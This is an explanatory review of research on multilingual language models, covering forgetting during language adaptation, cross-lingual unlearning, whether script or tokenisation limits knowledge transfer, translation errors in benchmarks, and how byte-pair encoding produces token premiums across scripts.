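With full training on Galician or Swahili, Hindi and Thai lost nearly twice as many points as the three European languages. With adapters, the two groups lost about the same, so most of the gap depends on the training method, which developers can choose. Owodunni and Kumar write that Thai and Hindi suffer disproportionately "across all methods", but in these figures, the two languages lose more with adapters only when the new language is Urdu, and then by about two points.

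LayRA did worse in Swahili than adapters in every layer, scoring 45.3 on XNLI compared with 47.7. It also didn't prevent the drop in Spanish on XCOPA, from 81.4 to 69.6 after Swahili training.

The script gap also reappeared when the researchers averaged the weights of the Galician and Swahili versions to get one model with both languages. German, Spanish and French stayed within about a point of their original XNLI scores, but Hindi fell by 4.1 points and Thai by 5.1. Hindi and Thai both scored lower than in either of the averaged models. In their main comparison, the researchers praise this method for retaining Latin-script languages, but they report the Hindi and Thai scores on this test only in an appendix.

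### Forgetting which language to answer in

Unlike an encoder, a generative model can answer in the wrong language. Vu, Barua and colleagues (2022), in *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Generation*, trained Google's mT5 to summarise English articles and then gave it articles in other languages. It often replied partly or wholly in English. When they tuned all the weights, the smallest version, with 300 million weights, never summarised Russian articles in Russian, while the largest, with 13 billion, did so 57.5% of the time. Freezing the model and learning only a short prefix for its input raised the largest version's rate to 84.4%.

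Summary quality fell most in languages with non-Latin scripts, such as Russian and Thai. Part of the difference may come from the scoring, which counts the pieces of text a summary shares with a reference summary. Mistakenly writing the summary in English may lower the score more for a Russian article than for a French one, because an English summary can still match some names and word fragments in a French reference but matches almost nothing in a Russian one.

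Later work on translation shows that a model can stop producing a language without having lost it. Liu and Niehues (2025), in *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation*, trained Llama 3 8B to translate between English and five other languages, then tested pairs it hadn't been trained on, such as German to Czech. The share of answers in the right language dropped from 85.1% to 22.1%, because the model had learned to translate German input into English. When they repeated the training with the instructions written in the target language, the share was 82.0%, and translation quality was higher than before any training.

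### How hard the training pushes

Liu and Niehues investigated why some translation studies find severe forgetting and others find almost none. They trained five models, with 175 million to 8 billion weights, on datasets of very different sizes. The main factor was the amount of training data relative to model size. Larger models forgot less. When the researchers used samples of 12,000, 120,000 and 1.2 million sentences per language pair from a single dataset, forgetting increased with sample size.

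Adapters gave no clear advantage over full training. This seems to contradict the results for Llama 3.1 above. Both teams used LoRA with a rank of 8, so the adapters don't explain the difference. Liu and Niehues suggest that the task matters. Their models could already translate well, so even full training had little to change. Learning Swahili or Urdu from raw text changes a model more, so using adapters to limit that change makes more difference.

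They don't analyse their results by script, but their two datasets allow a rough check of whether it matters. Forgetting was mild with the small dataset, which included Russian and Chinese for training and Hebrew, Japanese and Ukrainian for testing. It was severe with the large one, which paired Javanese, Malay and Tagalog with English for training and used Indonesian as the untrained test language. All of these languages normally use Latin letters, and Indonesian is closely related to Malay, yet the models built only for translation became very poor at translating into Indonesian. The datasets differ in both quality and size, so this is not a controlled test of script, but it shows that a shared script and a closely related training language can fail to protect a language when the training set is large enough.

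If training intensity determines how much a model forgets, the script gap may appear only at intermediate intensities. Light training leaves both Hindi and Spanish largely intact, as adapter training on Galician did. Very damaging training reduces both to minimal performance, as training on Urdu did. Studies that use different intensities could therefore disagree about the effect of script even if the underlying weakness were the same, so a fair comparison should test several intensities.

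### Remedies that mostly protect English

Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Target Language Adaptation of LLMs via Source-Shielded Updates*, protect a model's existing abilities by freezing some of its weights before further training. They run 500 English examples through the model and score each weight by multiplying its size by the strength of the signals that reach it. They then add up the scores in each column of a weight matrix, freeze the half of the columns with the highest totals, and continue pretraining the rest on text in a new language.

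The tests used OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and 200 million tokens of each new language. Full training lowered performance on English tasks by an average of 20.3% in the 7-billion-weight version and 22.3% in the 13-billion-weight version. With shielding, the losses were 3.4% and 2.8%. On every benchmark, the smaller model's average score in the new languages was also higher with shielding than with full training.

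The paper doesn't group its results by script, but it lists each new language's script and how adding that language affected English performance. The table shows how often the smaller model followed English instructions correctly and solved programming problems. Before training, these figures were 67.5% and 44.5%.

| Language added | Script | Share of web text | Instructions: full / shielded | Code: full / shielded |
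|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nepali | Devanagari | 0.0521% | 52.0 / 65.5 | 28.7 / 40.2 |
| Kyrgyz | Cyrillic | 0.0103% | 48.0 / 66.4 | 22.6 / 38.4 |
| Amharic | Ethiopic | 0.0032% | 49.5 / 66.1 | 26.8 / 39.6 |
| Hausa | Latin | 0.0032% | 41.7 / 68.8 | 12.8 / 39.0 |
| Igbo | Latin | 0.0007% | 36.9 / 67.0 | 20.1 / 42.1 |

Under full training, the two languages in Latin script did the most damage to English. Amharic and Hausa are useful to compare because they belong to the same language family and have the same share of web text but use different scripts. Hausa did more harm on both measures. The larger model also did worse after training on Hausa, following 40.5% of instructions compared with 50.6% after Amharic. On mathematical word problems, however, the two were level.

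This is the opposite of the apparent pattern in the Llama results, where the model retained old languages better if they shared a script with the new one. A shared script may hinder retention as well as help it, because training on Hausa updates many of the tokens the model also uses for English, while Amharic mostly has its own. Some of the damage was language mixing, which may happen more easily between languages with the same script. After training on Igbo with a rival method, the model answered an English question about caring for a wooden table in a blend of English and Igbo. Two pairs of scripts and one matched comparison are too little evidence to settle the matter, and the same number of tokens may cover less text in Amharic than in Hausa.

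Yamaguchi and colleagues measured retention only in English and code. Their method uses English examples to choose which weights to protect, so it may be less effective at preserving a third language the model had already learned. The results don't show whether adding Igbo would reduce a model's performance in Thai.

Aggarwal, Damle and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Two-Phase Continual Instruction Fine-tuning for Multilingual Adaptation in Large Language Models*, trained models first on English instructions and then on instructions in 11 other languages. The outcome depended on how similar the two sets were. When both sets came from the same kind of tasks, Mistral 7B's average score rose from 0.343 to 0.371 in English and from 0.238 to 0.338 in the other languages. When they started instead from a version that the company Mistral had tuned on different instructions, the English score fell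 from 0.449 to 0.332. The corresponding version of Llama 3 8B fell from 0.372 to 0.178 in English, and from 0.405 to 0.301 in the other languages, which the training was meant to improve.

The best remedy overall was to mix in English versions of the new instructions, equal to 10% of the second set. This raised Llama's English average from 0.178 to 0.345 and its multilingual average from 0.30 to 0.36. Mistral's English average rose from 0.332 to 0.404, but its multilingual average fell from 0.302 to 0.276. Adapters were unreliable here too, and Llama's multilingual average fell to 0.075 with them.

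Aggarwal and colleagues average their main results across languages without separating them by script, so a gain in Spanish could hide a loss in Thai. A breakdown by script would be possible, because their 11 training languages include Arabic, Japanese, Korean, Russian and Thai.

### When forgetting is the goal

Developers sometimes use unlearning methods to delete particular facts, such as personal data, from a model. Unlike catastrophic forgetting, successful unlearning removes only those facts, in every language, and preserves the model's general ability.

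Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models*, taught models facts about invented authors and then tried to remove those facts. They used English, Spanish, Italian, Hindi and Chinese, plus romanised Hindi and Chinese. Most methods either failed to remove the facts across languages or ruined the model. The exception was a method that finds and deletes the directions in the weights tied to the facts.

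The table shows the results of applying this method in English to Aya 23, a model designed to be multilingual. The removal score is a p-value, and the benchmark counts anything above 0.1 as success.

| Tested in | Removal score | General ability kept |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.315 | 92% |
| Italian | 0.263 | 88% |
| Spanish | 0.248 | 81% |
| Hindi | 0.040 | 65% |
| Hindi, romanised | 0.149 | 78% |
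| Chinese | 0.046 | 54% |
| Chinese, romanised | 0.153 | 81% |

In Hindi and Chinese, the facts remained and the model lost more of its general ability. Removing the facts directly in Hindi or Chinese passed the threshold, with scores of 0.194 and 0.124, but the model kept only 81% of its ability in each, compared with 89% to 96% for the three European languages.

Results for the romanised versions suggest that script matters, since these versions express the same content in different letters. But the effect isn't stable across models. In Llama 3, removal in English gave p-values of 0.040 for Hindi in Devanagari and 0.174 for romanised Hindi. In Llama 4, the values were 0.085 and 0.095, and neither passed. The p-values are also a poor measure of how much a model forgot, because they show only whether the test detected a remaining difference. Aya 23 was weaker in Hindi and Chinese to begin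 with, which could make its abilities in them easier to damage.

### Storing weights less precisely

Compression can make a model worse at a language without any further training, so the loss doesn't come from learning a new language. In quantisation, developers store each weight in fewer bits, for example 4 or 8 instead of 16, so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. This rounding changes every weight slightly.

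Marchisio, Dash and colleagues (2024) found in *How Does Quantization Affect Multilingual LLMs?* that quantization harmed languages in non-Latin scripts most. Standard tests also understated the harm. In Japanese, performance fell by an average of 1.7% on automatic tests but by 16.0% when people judged the answers to realistic prompts. Japanese has plenty of text, so a shortage of data probably doesn't explain the drop. Quantization adds no new language, so interference from one can't explain it either, which means that at least some of the inequality was in the model before anyone adapted it.

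## The case that script itself is the barrier

Languages written in the same script share many tokens, especially in names, numbers and borrowed words. Suppose a model learned from a German web page when a small Bavarian museum opened. A Spanish speaker asking about the museum will probably spell its name as the German page does, so the question will contain some of the tokens that appeared with the answer in training. A Hindi speaker will write the name in Devanagari, which produces entirely different tokens. Unless the model has also learned that both spellings refer to the same museum, it may fail to retrieve the date even though it has learned it. This is the strongest argument that script itself hinders transfer, because the problem would arise even for languages with plenty of training text.

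The best recent evidence that script itself is the barrier comes from studies of factual knowledge. These studies examine transfer and access to stored facts, but none of them measures forgetting.

### Shared tokens in an early model

Pires and colleagues looked for this effect in 2019 by comparing mBERT with a similar model trained only on English. They fine-tuned each model to find names in one of 16 languages and tested it in the others. For every pair of languages, they calculated how far the tokens in their names overlapped:

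overlap = (tokens in both languages' names) / (tokens in either language's names)

With the English-only model, transfer fell with token overlap, and scores were close to zero between different scripts. mBERT's scores stayed roughly level across a wide range of overlaps. Even pairs with almost no tokens in common scored between 40% and 70%, so pretraining on many languages had taught mBERT to connect languages without relying on shared letters.

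The paper's figures give mixed support to its rival explanation, word order. When mBERT was trained to tag parts of speech in one language that puts the verb before the object, it averaged 81.6% accuracy in others with that order and 66.5% in languages that put the verb last. But transfer from one verb-last language to another averaged only 64.2%, so a shared word order didn't always help.

Another of their tests shows that Latin script has no inherent advantage. People often write Hindi in Latin letters online and mix it with English. After training on standard Hindi and English, mBERT marked only 50.4% of words correctly in such text, compared with 86.6% when annotators had restored the Hindi words to Devanagari. mBERT had learned Hindi in Devanagari, so the Latin spellings were unfamiliar. Training on the mixed text itself raised the 50.4% score to 85.6%.

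Later work also suggests that shared tokens aren't the main route for transfer in general. *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (Stap, 2025) compared several predictors of how similarly a translation model represents two languages. The best predictor was the number of sentences that the training data contained in both languages, ahead of shared word pieces. *One Form to Transfer Them All* (2026) likewise reports that the gains from rewriting text in a common notation don't correspond to shared vocabulary.

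### Looking up a fact in another script

A model can use grammar to transfer a skill, such as finding verbs, from one language to another, but not to recognize that two unfamiliar strings name the same museum. *ECLeKTic* (2025) therefore distinguishes skill transfer from knowledge transfer, which means retrieving a fact in one language after learning it from text in another. The dataset's questions come from Wikipedia articles that exist in only one language. Each question appears in 12 languages, and models have to answer without searching the web. One question, from a Hindi article, is about the year Kreeda Bharti was founded (1992).

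For *MultiLoKo*, Hupkes and Bogoychev (2025) collected 500 questions of local interest in each of 31 languages, with human translations between English and the other 30. They tested 11 models and found that the language of a question substantially affected whether a model could answer it.

Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts*, used both datasets to test five open models that write out their reasoning before they answer: two sizes of Qwen3, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, GLM-4.5-Air and Olmo 3.1. They then fitted a regression, which estimates how much each factor contributes when the others stay the same:

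chance of a correct answer = constant + model + source language + a × reading score + b × same script + c × same family + d × same language

The source language is the one the fact comes from, and its term accounts for questions being harder in some languages than in others. The reading score is the model's accuracy in the question's language on Belebele, a comprehension test. Each Belebele question comes with a passage that contains the answer, so the test measures command of the language rather than stored knowledge. The last three factors are either 1 (yes) or 0 (no).

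In the regression, a shared script raised the chance of a correct answer by 12.1 percentage points on *ECLeKTic* and 13.3 on *MultiLoKo*, as much as a 12 to 14 point increase in the model's reading score would. Language family and language identity had no significant additional effect. A model that reads Spanish and German equally well should therefore find a question about a German fact about as easy in Spanish as in German. A logistic regression, which is designed for yes-or-no outcomes, gave similar estimates for script, at 12.4 and 13.7 points.

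The choice of languages limits this result. Seven of the 12 languages in *ECLeKTic* use Latin script. The other five are Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Hindi and Hebrew, of which only Chinese and Japanese share characters. In *MultiLoKo*, every translation is into or out of English. So when two languages in these data share a script, it is almost always Latin. The regression therefore can't separate the benefit of a shared script from a benefit specific to Latin-script languages. For example, a fact from an Italian article may be more likely to have also appeared in English text. Testing transfer between Hindi and Marathi, or between Arabic and Persian, would be a better test.

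The size of the effect is also uncertain. Bandarkar and colleagues report raw accuracy on *ECLeKTic* for three of the models, which scored only 6 to 7 points higher on same-script questions. The regression implies an average accuracy of about 45%, but these models scored between 21% and 28%. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

### Whether the fact is missing or out of reach

A model can fail a cross-script question because of storage or access. In a storage failure, its weights don't contain the fact in any form it could use in the other script. In an access failure, the weights do contain the fact in a usable form, but the model doesn't retrieve it in response to the question.

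To test for access failures, Bandarkar and colleagues wrote the opening of each model's reasoning. The opening included the key name from the question, spelled as in its source language. A control version used the same wording but stopped just before the name. The table shows accuracy on *ECLeKTic*.

| Model | Cross-script, control | Cross-script, name supplied | Same script, control | Same script, name supplied |
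|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 19.3% | 20.7% | 24.8% | 25.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 26.1% | 28.6% | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 22.6% | 24.7% | 30.1% | 31.2% |

On average, supplying the name added 2.1 points on cross-script questions and 0.5 on the rest. The script explanation predicts this difference, since a Spanish question usually contains the German name already. But supplying the name closed only about a quarter of the gap between the two kinds of question, so most of the gap must have other causes.

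The team then trained two models to work out the original name themselves. Google's Gemini wrote questions in various languages, each with sample reasoning about what an odd spelling might stand for. One sample has a Hungarian question about when "Dzeelda" came out, followed by reasoning that identifies it as the video game Zelda. The researchers rewrote the samples in each model's style, then used 387 to train an adapter for Qwen3-30B and 599 to train one for GPT-OSS-120B.

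This kind of training can help because the models nearly always reason in English, whatever the language of the question. If a model converts a Hindi spelling into the wrong English one, it goes on to reason about a name it didn't see in training. If it lists several possible original spellings, the list may include the one it learned, and the model can then retrieve the fact as though the question had contained that spelling.

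The samples taught a way of reasoning, and the researchers didn't require their answers to be correct. So if a model could recall a fact only after this training, the fact was probably already in its weights, and the model had failed to access it. But the improvement was small. Qwen3-30B's accuracy on *ECLeKTic* rose from 18.1% to 18.9% overall and from 15.1% to 16.3% in languages with non-Latin scripts. This gain shows that some failures are failures of access, but it can't show that most are.

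In *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*, Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim that models can usually access what they learned in another language, but are less confident when answering. They asked a model each question ten times. If a model had no access in Hebrew to what it learned in Hindi, its Hebrew answers for the founding year of Kreeda Bharti should be unrelated to the correct year, 1992. If it was only less confident in Hebrew, its answers should scatter around 1992 and their average should match the Hindi answer. For about 90% of questions in *ECLeKTic*, the averaged answers in the two languages were as close to each other as correct answers normally are.

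That figure may overstate how often the fact is accessible, because giving the same wrong answer in both languages also counts as agreement. Piratla and colleagues acknowledge that the method also provides little information about languages the model has barely seen.

Their other results support the idea that names are the main difficulty. When they put the source-language spelling of names into the translated questions, Gemini 2.0 models recovered 60% to 70% of the accuracy they had lost. Bandarkar and colleagues found a much smaller effect, but the two teams used different models and put the name in different places. Piratla and colleagues also give an example of a name that models recognized across scripts. Models correctly answered a question about Pavagadh, a place in Hindu legend, in almost every language, although its name appears on the web only in Hindi, English and Korean, so they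 must have connected it with spellings they had never seen.

A training experiment in Persian found much less access to facts learned in English. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026), researchers removed selected facts from the Persian text used in continued pretraining, then tested whether the model could supply them from its English. It could supply only a small fraction. Performance was close to chance for people and things that English text rarely mentions, and limited even for those it mentions often. The paper gives the difference in script as one possible reason. Testing this would require repeating the experiment with a language in Latin script.

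### How a model chooses which script to write

If a model stored knowledge separately for each script, changing the script of an answer should also disrupt its content. *The Latin Substrate* (Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues, 2026) examines how script and content are connected inside four open models, two from Llama 3.1 and two from Aya Expanse.

They first decoded the models' intermediate layers as if each were the last. When an older model, Llama 2, rewrote the Malayalam word for "tiger" in Devanagari, pieces of the romanised form *kaduva* appeared in the middle and upper layers before the Devanagari letters did. This happened to some degree in all the models and with target scripts including Arabic, Telugu, Cyrillic and Greek. Such decoding shows only that romanised forms can be read out of a layer, and the model may not depend on them.

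The researchers then altered the models' internal states. For Hindi and Arabic, they gave each model the same sentences in native script and in romanised form, and calculated the average difference between its internal states in the two cases. Adding this difference to every layer while the model generated a new answer usually switched the answer into Latin letters, and subtracting it did the reverse. The meaning mostly stayed the same. For example, a Hindi question about managing time still received advice on that topic, but in romanised Hindi.

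The difference calculated from Hindi and Arabic also pushed most other non-Latin languages into Latin script, including those written in Cyrillic, Greek and Thai. Applied in the opposite direction, it pushed Latin-script languages towards different scripts, with Polish sometimes drifting towards Cyrillic, Indonesian towards Thai and French towards Arabic. The models seem to represent a general contrast between Latin script and all other scripts.

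To find the components responsible, Gurgurov and colleagues examined attention heads, the parts of each layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. They ran the model on both versions of a sentence and recorded the output of every head. Then they ran the romanised version again with one head's output replaced by its output from the native-script run. For each replacement, they measured the change in

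m = log(total weight on native-script tokens) − log(total weight on Latin tokens)

where the weights are the model's scores for possible next tokens, before it converts them into probabilities. An increase of 1 in m multiplies the odds of a native-script token by about 2.7.

In the smaller Llama model, a few attention heads in the later layers had large effects and most had almost none. Replacing the outputs of the top five heads throughout an answer switched it from romanised Hindi to Devanagari for all 70 test prompts. Replacing them only at the first token worked for 36% of prompts, and replacing the outputs of five random heads never worked. Heads identified using Hindi or Arabic also controlled the script in most of five other languages, including Russian and Japanese.

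The reverse switch, from Devanagari to Latin letters, was harder. Using the same five heads worked for 77% of prompts, and no individual head had a large effect. When the researchers set the outputs of the top ten heads to zero, 20% of the answers that should have been in native script came out in Latin letters, but no answers that should have been in Latin letters came out in native script. They conclude that Latin script is the models' default and that a small set of heads produces the other scripts.

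The findings support only part of the case for script. They suggest that Latin script has a special position in these models, which could make names from Latin-script languages easier to handle. But they also suggest that scripts largely share content and that the model settles on a script late, which is hard to reconcile with a separate store of knowledge for each script. The experiments involved rewriting words and answering open-ended questions, so they don't show whether the same heads are involved when a model fails to recall a fact.

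### Facts compared with reasoning

The main reply to the script explanation is that the barrier appears almost only in factual recall. In *Are Multilingual Models Improving?*, Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues (2026) used a new measure of transfer to test 20 models on three kinds of question.

The usual measures change whenever a model improves in the source language, so the researchers needed a different one. Suppose two models each try three questions many times. The invented figures show the share of tries each model got right.

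| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, source language | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.50 |
| Model A, other languages | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.40 |
| Model B, source language | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.83 |
| Model B, other languages | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.67 |

Both models carry over about four fifths of their source-language performance to the other languages. Model B scores higher in the source language, which raises both its average in the other languages (0.67 against 0.40) and its gap between languages (0.17 against 0.10). B therefore looks better at transfer when judged by the average and worse when judged by the gap.

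The hardness adjusted transfer (HAT) score removes this effect by giving every level of difficulty the same weight:

HAT = 2 ∫₀¹ E[T | S = s] ds

S is the share of tries that a model gets right on a question in the source language, and T is its share in the other languages. E[T | S = s] is the average of T over all questions with S = s. If transfer is perfect, T equals S, the integral is ½ and the score is 1. In practice, Bajpai and colleagues ask each question ten times per language and fit a straight line through zero, T = mS. The HAT score is then the slope:

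m = Σst / Σs²

For Model A, this is (1.0 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) / (1.0² + 0.5²) = 1.0 / 1.25 = 0.8. For Model B, it is 1.8 / 2.25, also 0.8.

The correction also matters for real models. GPT-OSS-120B answered 25.4% of translated *ECLeKTic* questions correctly and GPT-OSS-20B answered 18.0%, but their HAT scores were 82.2 and 80.1 out of 100, so most of the larger model's advantage came from knowing more in the first place.

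Bajpai and colleagues then compared target languages that share the source language's script with those that don't. They used *ECLeKTic* for factual recall, MGSMv2 (a corrected set of school mathematics problems), and MMLU-ProX-Lite (multiple-choice questions on academic concepts). They treated English as the source language in the last two.

| Type of question | Same script | Different script | Difference |
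|---|---|---|---|
| Factual recall | 79.1 | 61.7 | +17.4 ± 7.4 |
| Mathematics | 89.6 | 89.1 | +0.5 ± 2.9 |
| Conceptual questions | 79.0 | 80.9 | −1.9 ± 1.4 |

A change of script lowered factual recall considerably but had almost no effect on the other two tests. If different scripts blocked transfer between languages in general, mathematics scores should have fallen as well. Bajpai and colleagues suggest that factual recall requires a model to match names across languages, while the other tests mainly require reasoning. This fits the experiments in which supplying a name helped.

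However, the three comparisons cover different sets of languages. In the conceptual questions, the same-script group includes four low-resource languages (Swahili, Yoruba, Zulu and Wolof), which probably lower its average and could hide an advantage from shared script. The same-script languages in *ECLeKTic* are six large European languages and Indonesian, so the amount of data could exaggerate the effect of script.

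High scores in mathematics may also hide gaps between languages that harder problems would reveal. *XLGoBench* (2026) tests models on algorithmic puzzles of increasing complexity in English and six other languages. Models solved nearly all the easy puzzles in every language. Gaps appeared only at intermediate levels and were largest in Tamil and Telugu. The other six languages all use non-Latin scripts, so script alone can't explain why these two did worst. The paper suggests that Tamil and Telugu have the least training data of the six.

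Reasoning before answering reduces the loss between languages. When reasoning was switched off, Gemini 2.5 Flash's HAT score fell from 81.7 to 60.4 on factual recall, from 98.7 to 89.8 on mathematics and from 97.5 to 88.9 on conceptual questions. The large drop on factual recall is further evidence that part of the problem is access to stored facts, since reasoning can't add facts that the weights don't contain.

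Transfer has also improved over time on some tasks. Bajpai and colleagues divided the models by whether their training data ended before January 2025, but grouped some later models with the older ones when that fitted the results better. The median score rose from 90 to 97 in mathematics and from 75 to 93 on conceptual questions. They found no such rise in factual recall, where they describe progress as stalled.

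Splitting the models strictly by date gives a more favourable result. The median rises from 90.7 to 97.6 in mathematics, from 73.2 to 88.4 on conceptual questions and from 65.2 to 75.0 in factual recall. Factual recall clearly improved, though by less than performance on conceptual questions. Part of that improvement may reflect who made the models, because the later group contains only models from Google and Anthropic. Other evidence suggests that the barrier depends on the model. In *Not Truly Multilingual* (2026), leading models could use examples in one Punjabi script almost as well as examples in another, while some open models couldn't.

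### Errors in the tests

Some of the measured gap between languages comes from errors in the tests. Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, examined the original version of the mathematics test MGSM, which has 250 English problems translated into ten other languages. Some translations changed the problem. In German, a discount on "every second glass" became a discount on each additional glass. The program that read the models' answers also misinterpreted French numbers, which use a comma where English uses a point, and didn't recognise Bengali numerals. Correcting both kinds of error raised the Bengali score of Google's Gemma 3 27B from 45.2% to 91.2%.

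The table shows GPT-5's original scores and the corrected scores of five models.

| | English | French | Swahili | Bengali | Telugu | Thai |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, original test | 97.6 | 80.0 | 95.2 | 94.4 | 92.4 | 94.0 |
| GPT-5 | 99.6 | 98.4 | 98.4 | 99.2 | 99.6 | 98.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.6 | 100.0 | 98.4 | 99.2 | 98.4 | 98.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.6 | 98.8 | 99.2 | 98.8 | 99.2 | 100.0 |
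| GPT-5 Nano | 97.6 | 96.0 | 93.2 | 93.2 | 90.0 | 92.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.6 | 97.6 | 81.2 | 94.8 | 98.0 | 95.6 |

On the original test, GPT-5 seemed to do far worse in French than in Swahili or Bengali, which neither script nor a shortage of data could explain. After the corrections, the three strongest models had almost no gaps left, and those that remained amounted to a few questions out of 250.

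In tests of newer systems, too, a small number of bad translations can account for much of an apparent gap between languages. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026) compares how AI agents handle the same tasks in different languages. When an agent passed a task in English but never in the other language, a defective translation was the cause 59% of the time, even though such defects affected at most 6.4% of the dataset.

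Factual recall is particularly vulnerable here because rare names often have no agreed spelling in another script. Piratla and colleagues checked some of the questions on which models gave consistently different answers in two languages and found translation errors. In one question, the festival name Rock Basement had become "Rock Cellar" in Chinese. Bandarkar and colleagues accept that such problems could inflate their regression result, but argue that their other two experiments avoid them because they measure improvement. This defence is incomplete, because supplying the original name also repairs a badly translated question, and learning to guess the original name helps a model cope with one. Part of the measured barrier may therefore come from the translated questions. However, people who ask about foreign places face the same uncertainty over spelling, so this part isn't merely a flaw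 in the test.

The scores of the weaker models in the table also count against script as a general explanation. GPT-OSS-20B did worst in Swahili, which shares its script with English, and scored 13.6 points higher in Bengali. GPT-5 Nano did equally well in both languages. For mathematics, at least, the Latin script doesn't make up for a shortage of text. It is unclear whether it does for factual recall, because *ECLeKTic*, which shows the clearest script gap, includes neither Swahili nor Yoruba. Adding them would show whether models answer questions in a low-resource language better when it shares a script with the source of the answer.

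## The case that the tokeniser is the cause

A language model receives text as tokens, and the number of tokens depends heavily on the language. The tokeniser of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, turns a sentence that needs 20 tokens in English into about 380 tokens in Shan. On one view, differences like this explain unequal transfer and forgetting better than script does. Developers built most vocabularies mainly from English text, so tokenisers split words in many other scripts into small, uninformative pieces. If that is the cause, the disadvantage comes from an engineering choice, and better tokenisers would remove it.

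Experiments show that developers can make token counts far more equal across languages. Results are mixed on whether this improves a model's command of a language, and none of the experiments below measured forgetting.

### From letters to bytes

The Unicode standard gives every character a number called a code point, and the usual storage format, UTF-8, writes each code point as one to four bytes. A plain Latin letter takes one byte, a Greek or Cyrillic letter takes two, and a Devanagari, Thai or Ethiopic character takes three.

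The Hindi word भाषा (*bhāṣā*, "language") looks like two characters, because each vowel sign attaches to the consonant before it. It has four code points and twelve bytes, shown here in the hexadecimal notation programmers use:

| Character | Sound | Bytes |
|---|---|---|
| भ | *bh* | E0 A4 AD |
| ा | *ā* | E0 A4 BE |
| ष | *ṣ* | E0 A4 B7 |
| ा | *ā* | E0 A4 BE |

The English word has four times as many visible characters but takes only eight bytes. Most recent tokenisers start from bytes, because 256 byte values are enough to encode text in any script. If a Devanagari letter has no token of its own, the tokeniser splits it into two or three tokens.

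### How byte-pair encoding fills a vocabulary

Byte-pair encoding (BPE) is the most common way to decide which strings get their own tokens. It starts with single bytes and counts every adjacent pair in a sample of text. It then replaces the most frequent pair with a new token throughout the sample, and repeats both steps until the vocabulary reaches its planned size.

Suppose the sample has ten words: *the* five times, *then* three times, and *he* and भाषा once each. Pairs can't cross a space, and there is room for four new tokens.

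| Merge | Pair joined | Times it occurs | New token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | h + e | 9 | he |
| 2 | t + he | 8 | the |
| 3 | E0 + A4 | 4 | E0 A4 |
| 4 | the + n | 3 | then |

Every English word is now a single token, while भाषा still needs eight. The only merge that came from Hindi produced E0 A4, which is the first two of the three bytes in many Devanagari characters and not a complete letter. *MoTo* (Altıntaş and Raffel, 2026) uses the term "scaffold tokens" for entries that serve mainly as building blocks for longer ones. The fifth merge would have completed the vowel sign ा, but the vocabulary is full. With more Hindi in the sample, the Hindi merges would have come earlier.

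More Hindi text doesn't always help, however. Before counting pairs, a tokeniser splits text into chunks by fixed rules, and no merge can cross between chunks. *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* (Arnett, Chang and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that many common rules cut Hindi, Tamil and Sinhala into units smaller than a letter with its marks. If a rule separates vowel signs from consonants, भाषा can never become one token, however much Hindi the sample contains. Such rules can hurt Latin-script languages too. One meant for English contractions such as *I'd* splits the Turkish *Türkiye'de* ("in Turkey") into *Türkiye*, *'d* and *e*.

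### What makes up the token premium

The token premium is the number of tokens in a text in one language divided by the number in its English version. In *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages*, Churchill and Skiena (2026) calculated it for ten tokenisers released between 2018 and 2024, using 997 sentences translated by humans into 200 written languages. The table shows some of their results.

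| Language | Script | GPT-2/3 | GPT-3.5/4 | Llama 3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | Simplified characters | 3.19 | 1.89 | 1.30 | 1.26 |
| Vietnamese | Latin | 4.60 | 2.47 | 1.40 | 1.50 |
| Urdu | Arabic | 6.33 | 4.43 | 3.13 | 1.68 |
| Hindi | Devanagari | 7.51 | 4.83 | 2.56 | 1.59 |
| Bengali | Bengali | 9.70 | 5.89 | 5.85 | 1.72 |
| Telugu | Telugu | 13.18 | 8.44 | 8.44 | 1.96 |
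| Shan | Burmese | 19.09 | 15.33 | 15.13 | 8.10 |

Churchill and Skiena also plotted the average premium against each language's number of speakers. Among languages with fewer speakers, those in Latin script, such as Danish and Norwegian, have premiums close to English's, while those in other scripts have much higher premiums. Hindi, Bengali and Urdu still average three to four times as many tokens as English, even though they are among the world's most widely spoken languages.

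The fall in Hindi's premium from 7.51 to 1.59 is strong evidence that developers can choose how large the premium is, because neither Devanagari nor UTF-8 changed. OpenAI's vocabulary grew from about 50,000 entries to 200,000, and the number of three-byte characters in it rose from 195 to 4,561. But GPT-4o still needs 5.91 times as many tokens for Amharic as for English, and 8.10 times as many for Shan.

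A low premium doesn't always mean that a tokeniser handles a language well. The tokeniser of Google's T5 appears to encode Chinese in 0.29 times as many tokens as English. The more likely reason is that it replaced long stretches of Chinese with a single "unknown" token, which loses the text. Churchill and Skiena presume instead that its vocabulary includes many Chinese characters, but they count only ten three-byte characters of any kind in it.

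The premium can be split into two factors:

premium = (bytes in the language / bytes in English) × (English bytes per token / the language's bytes per token)

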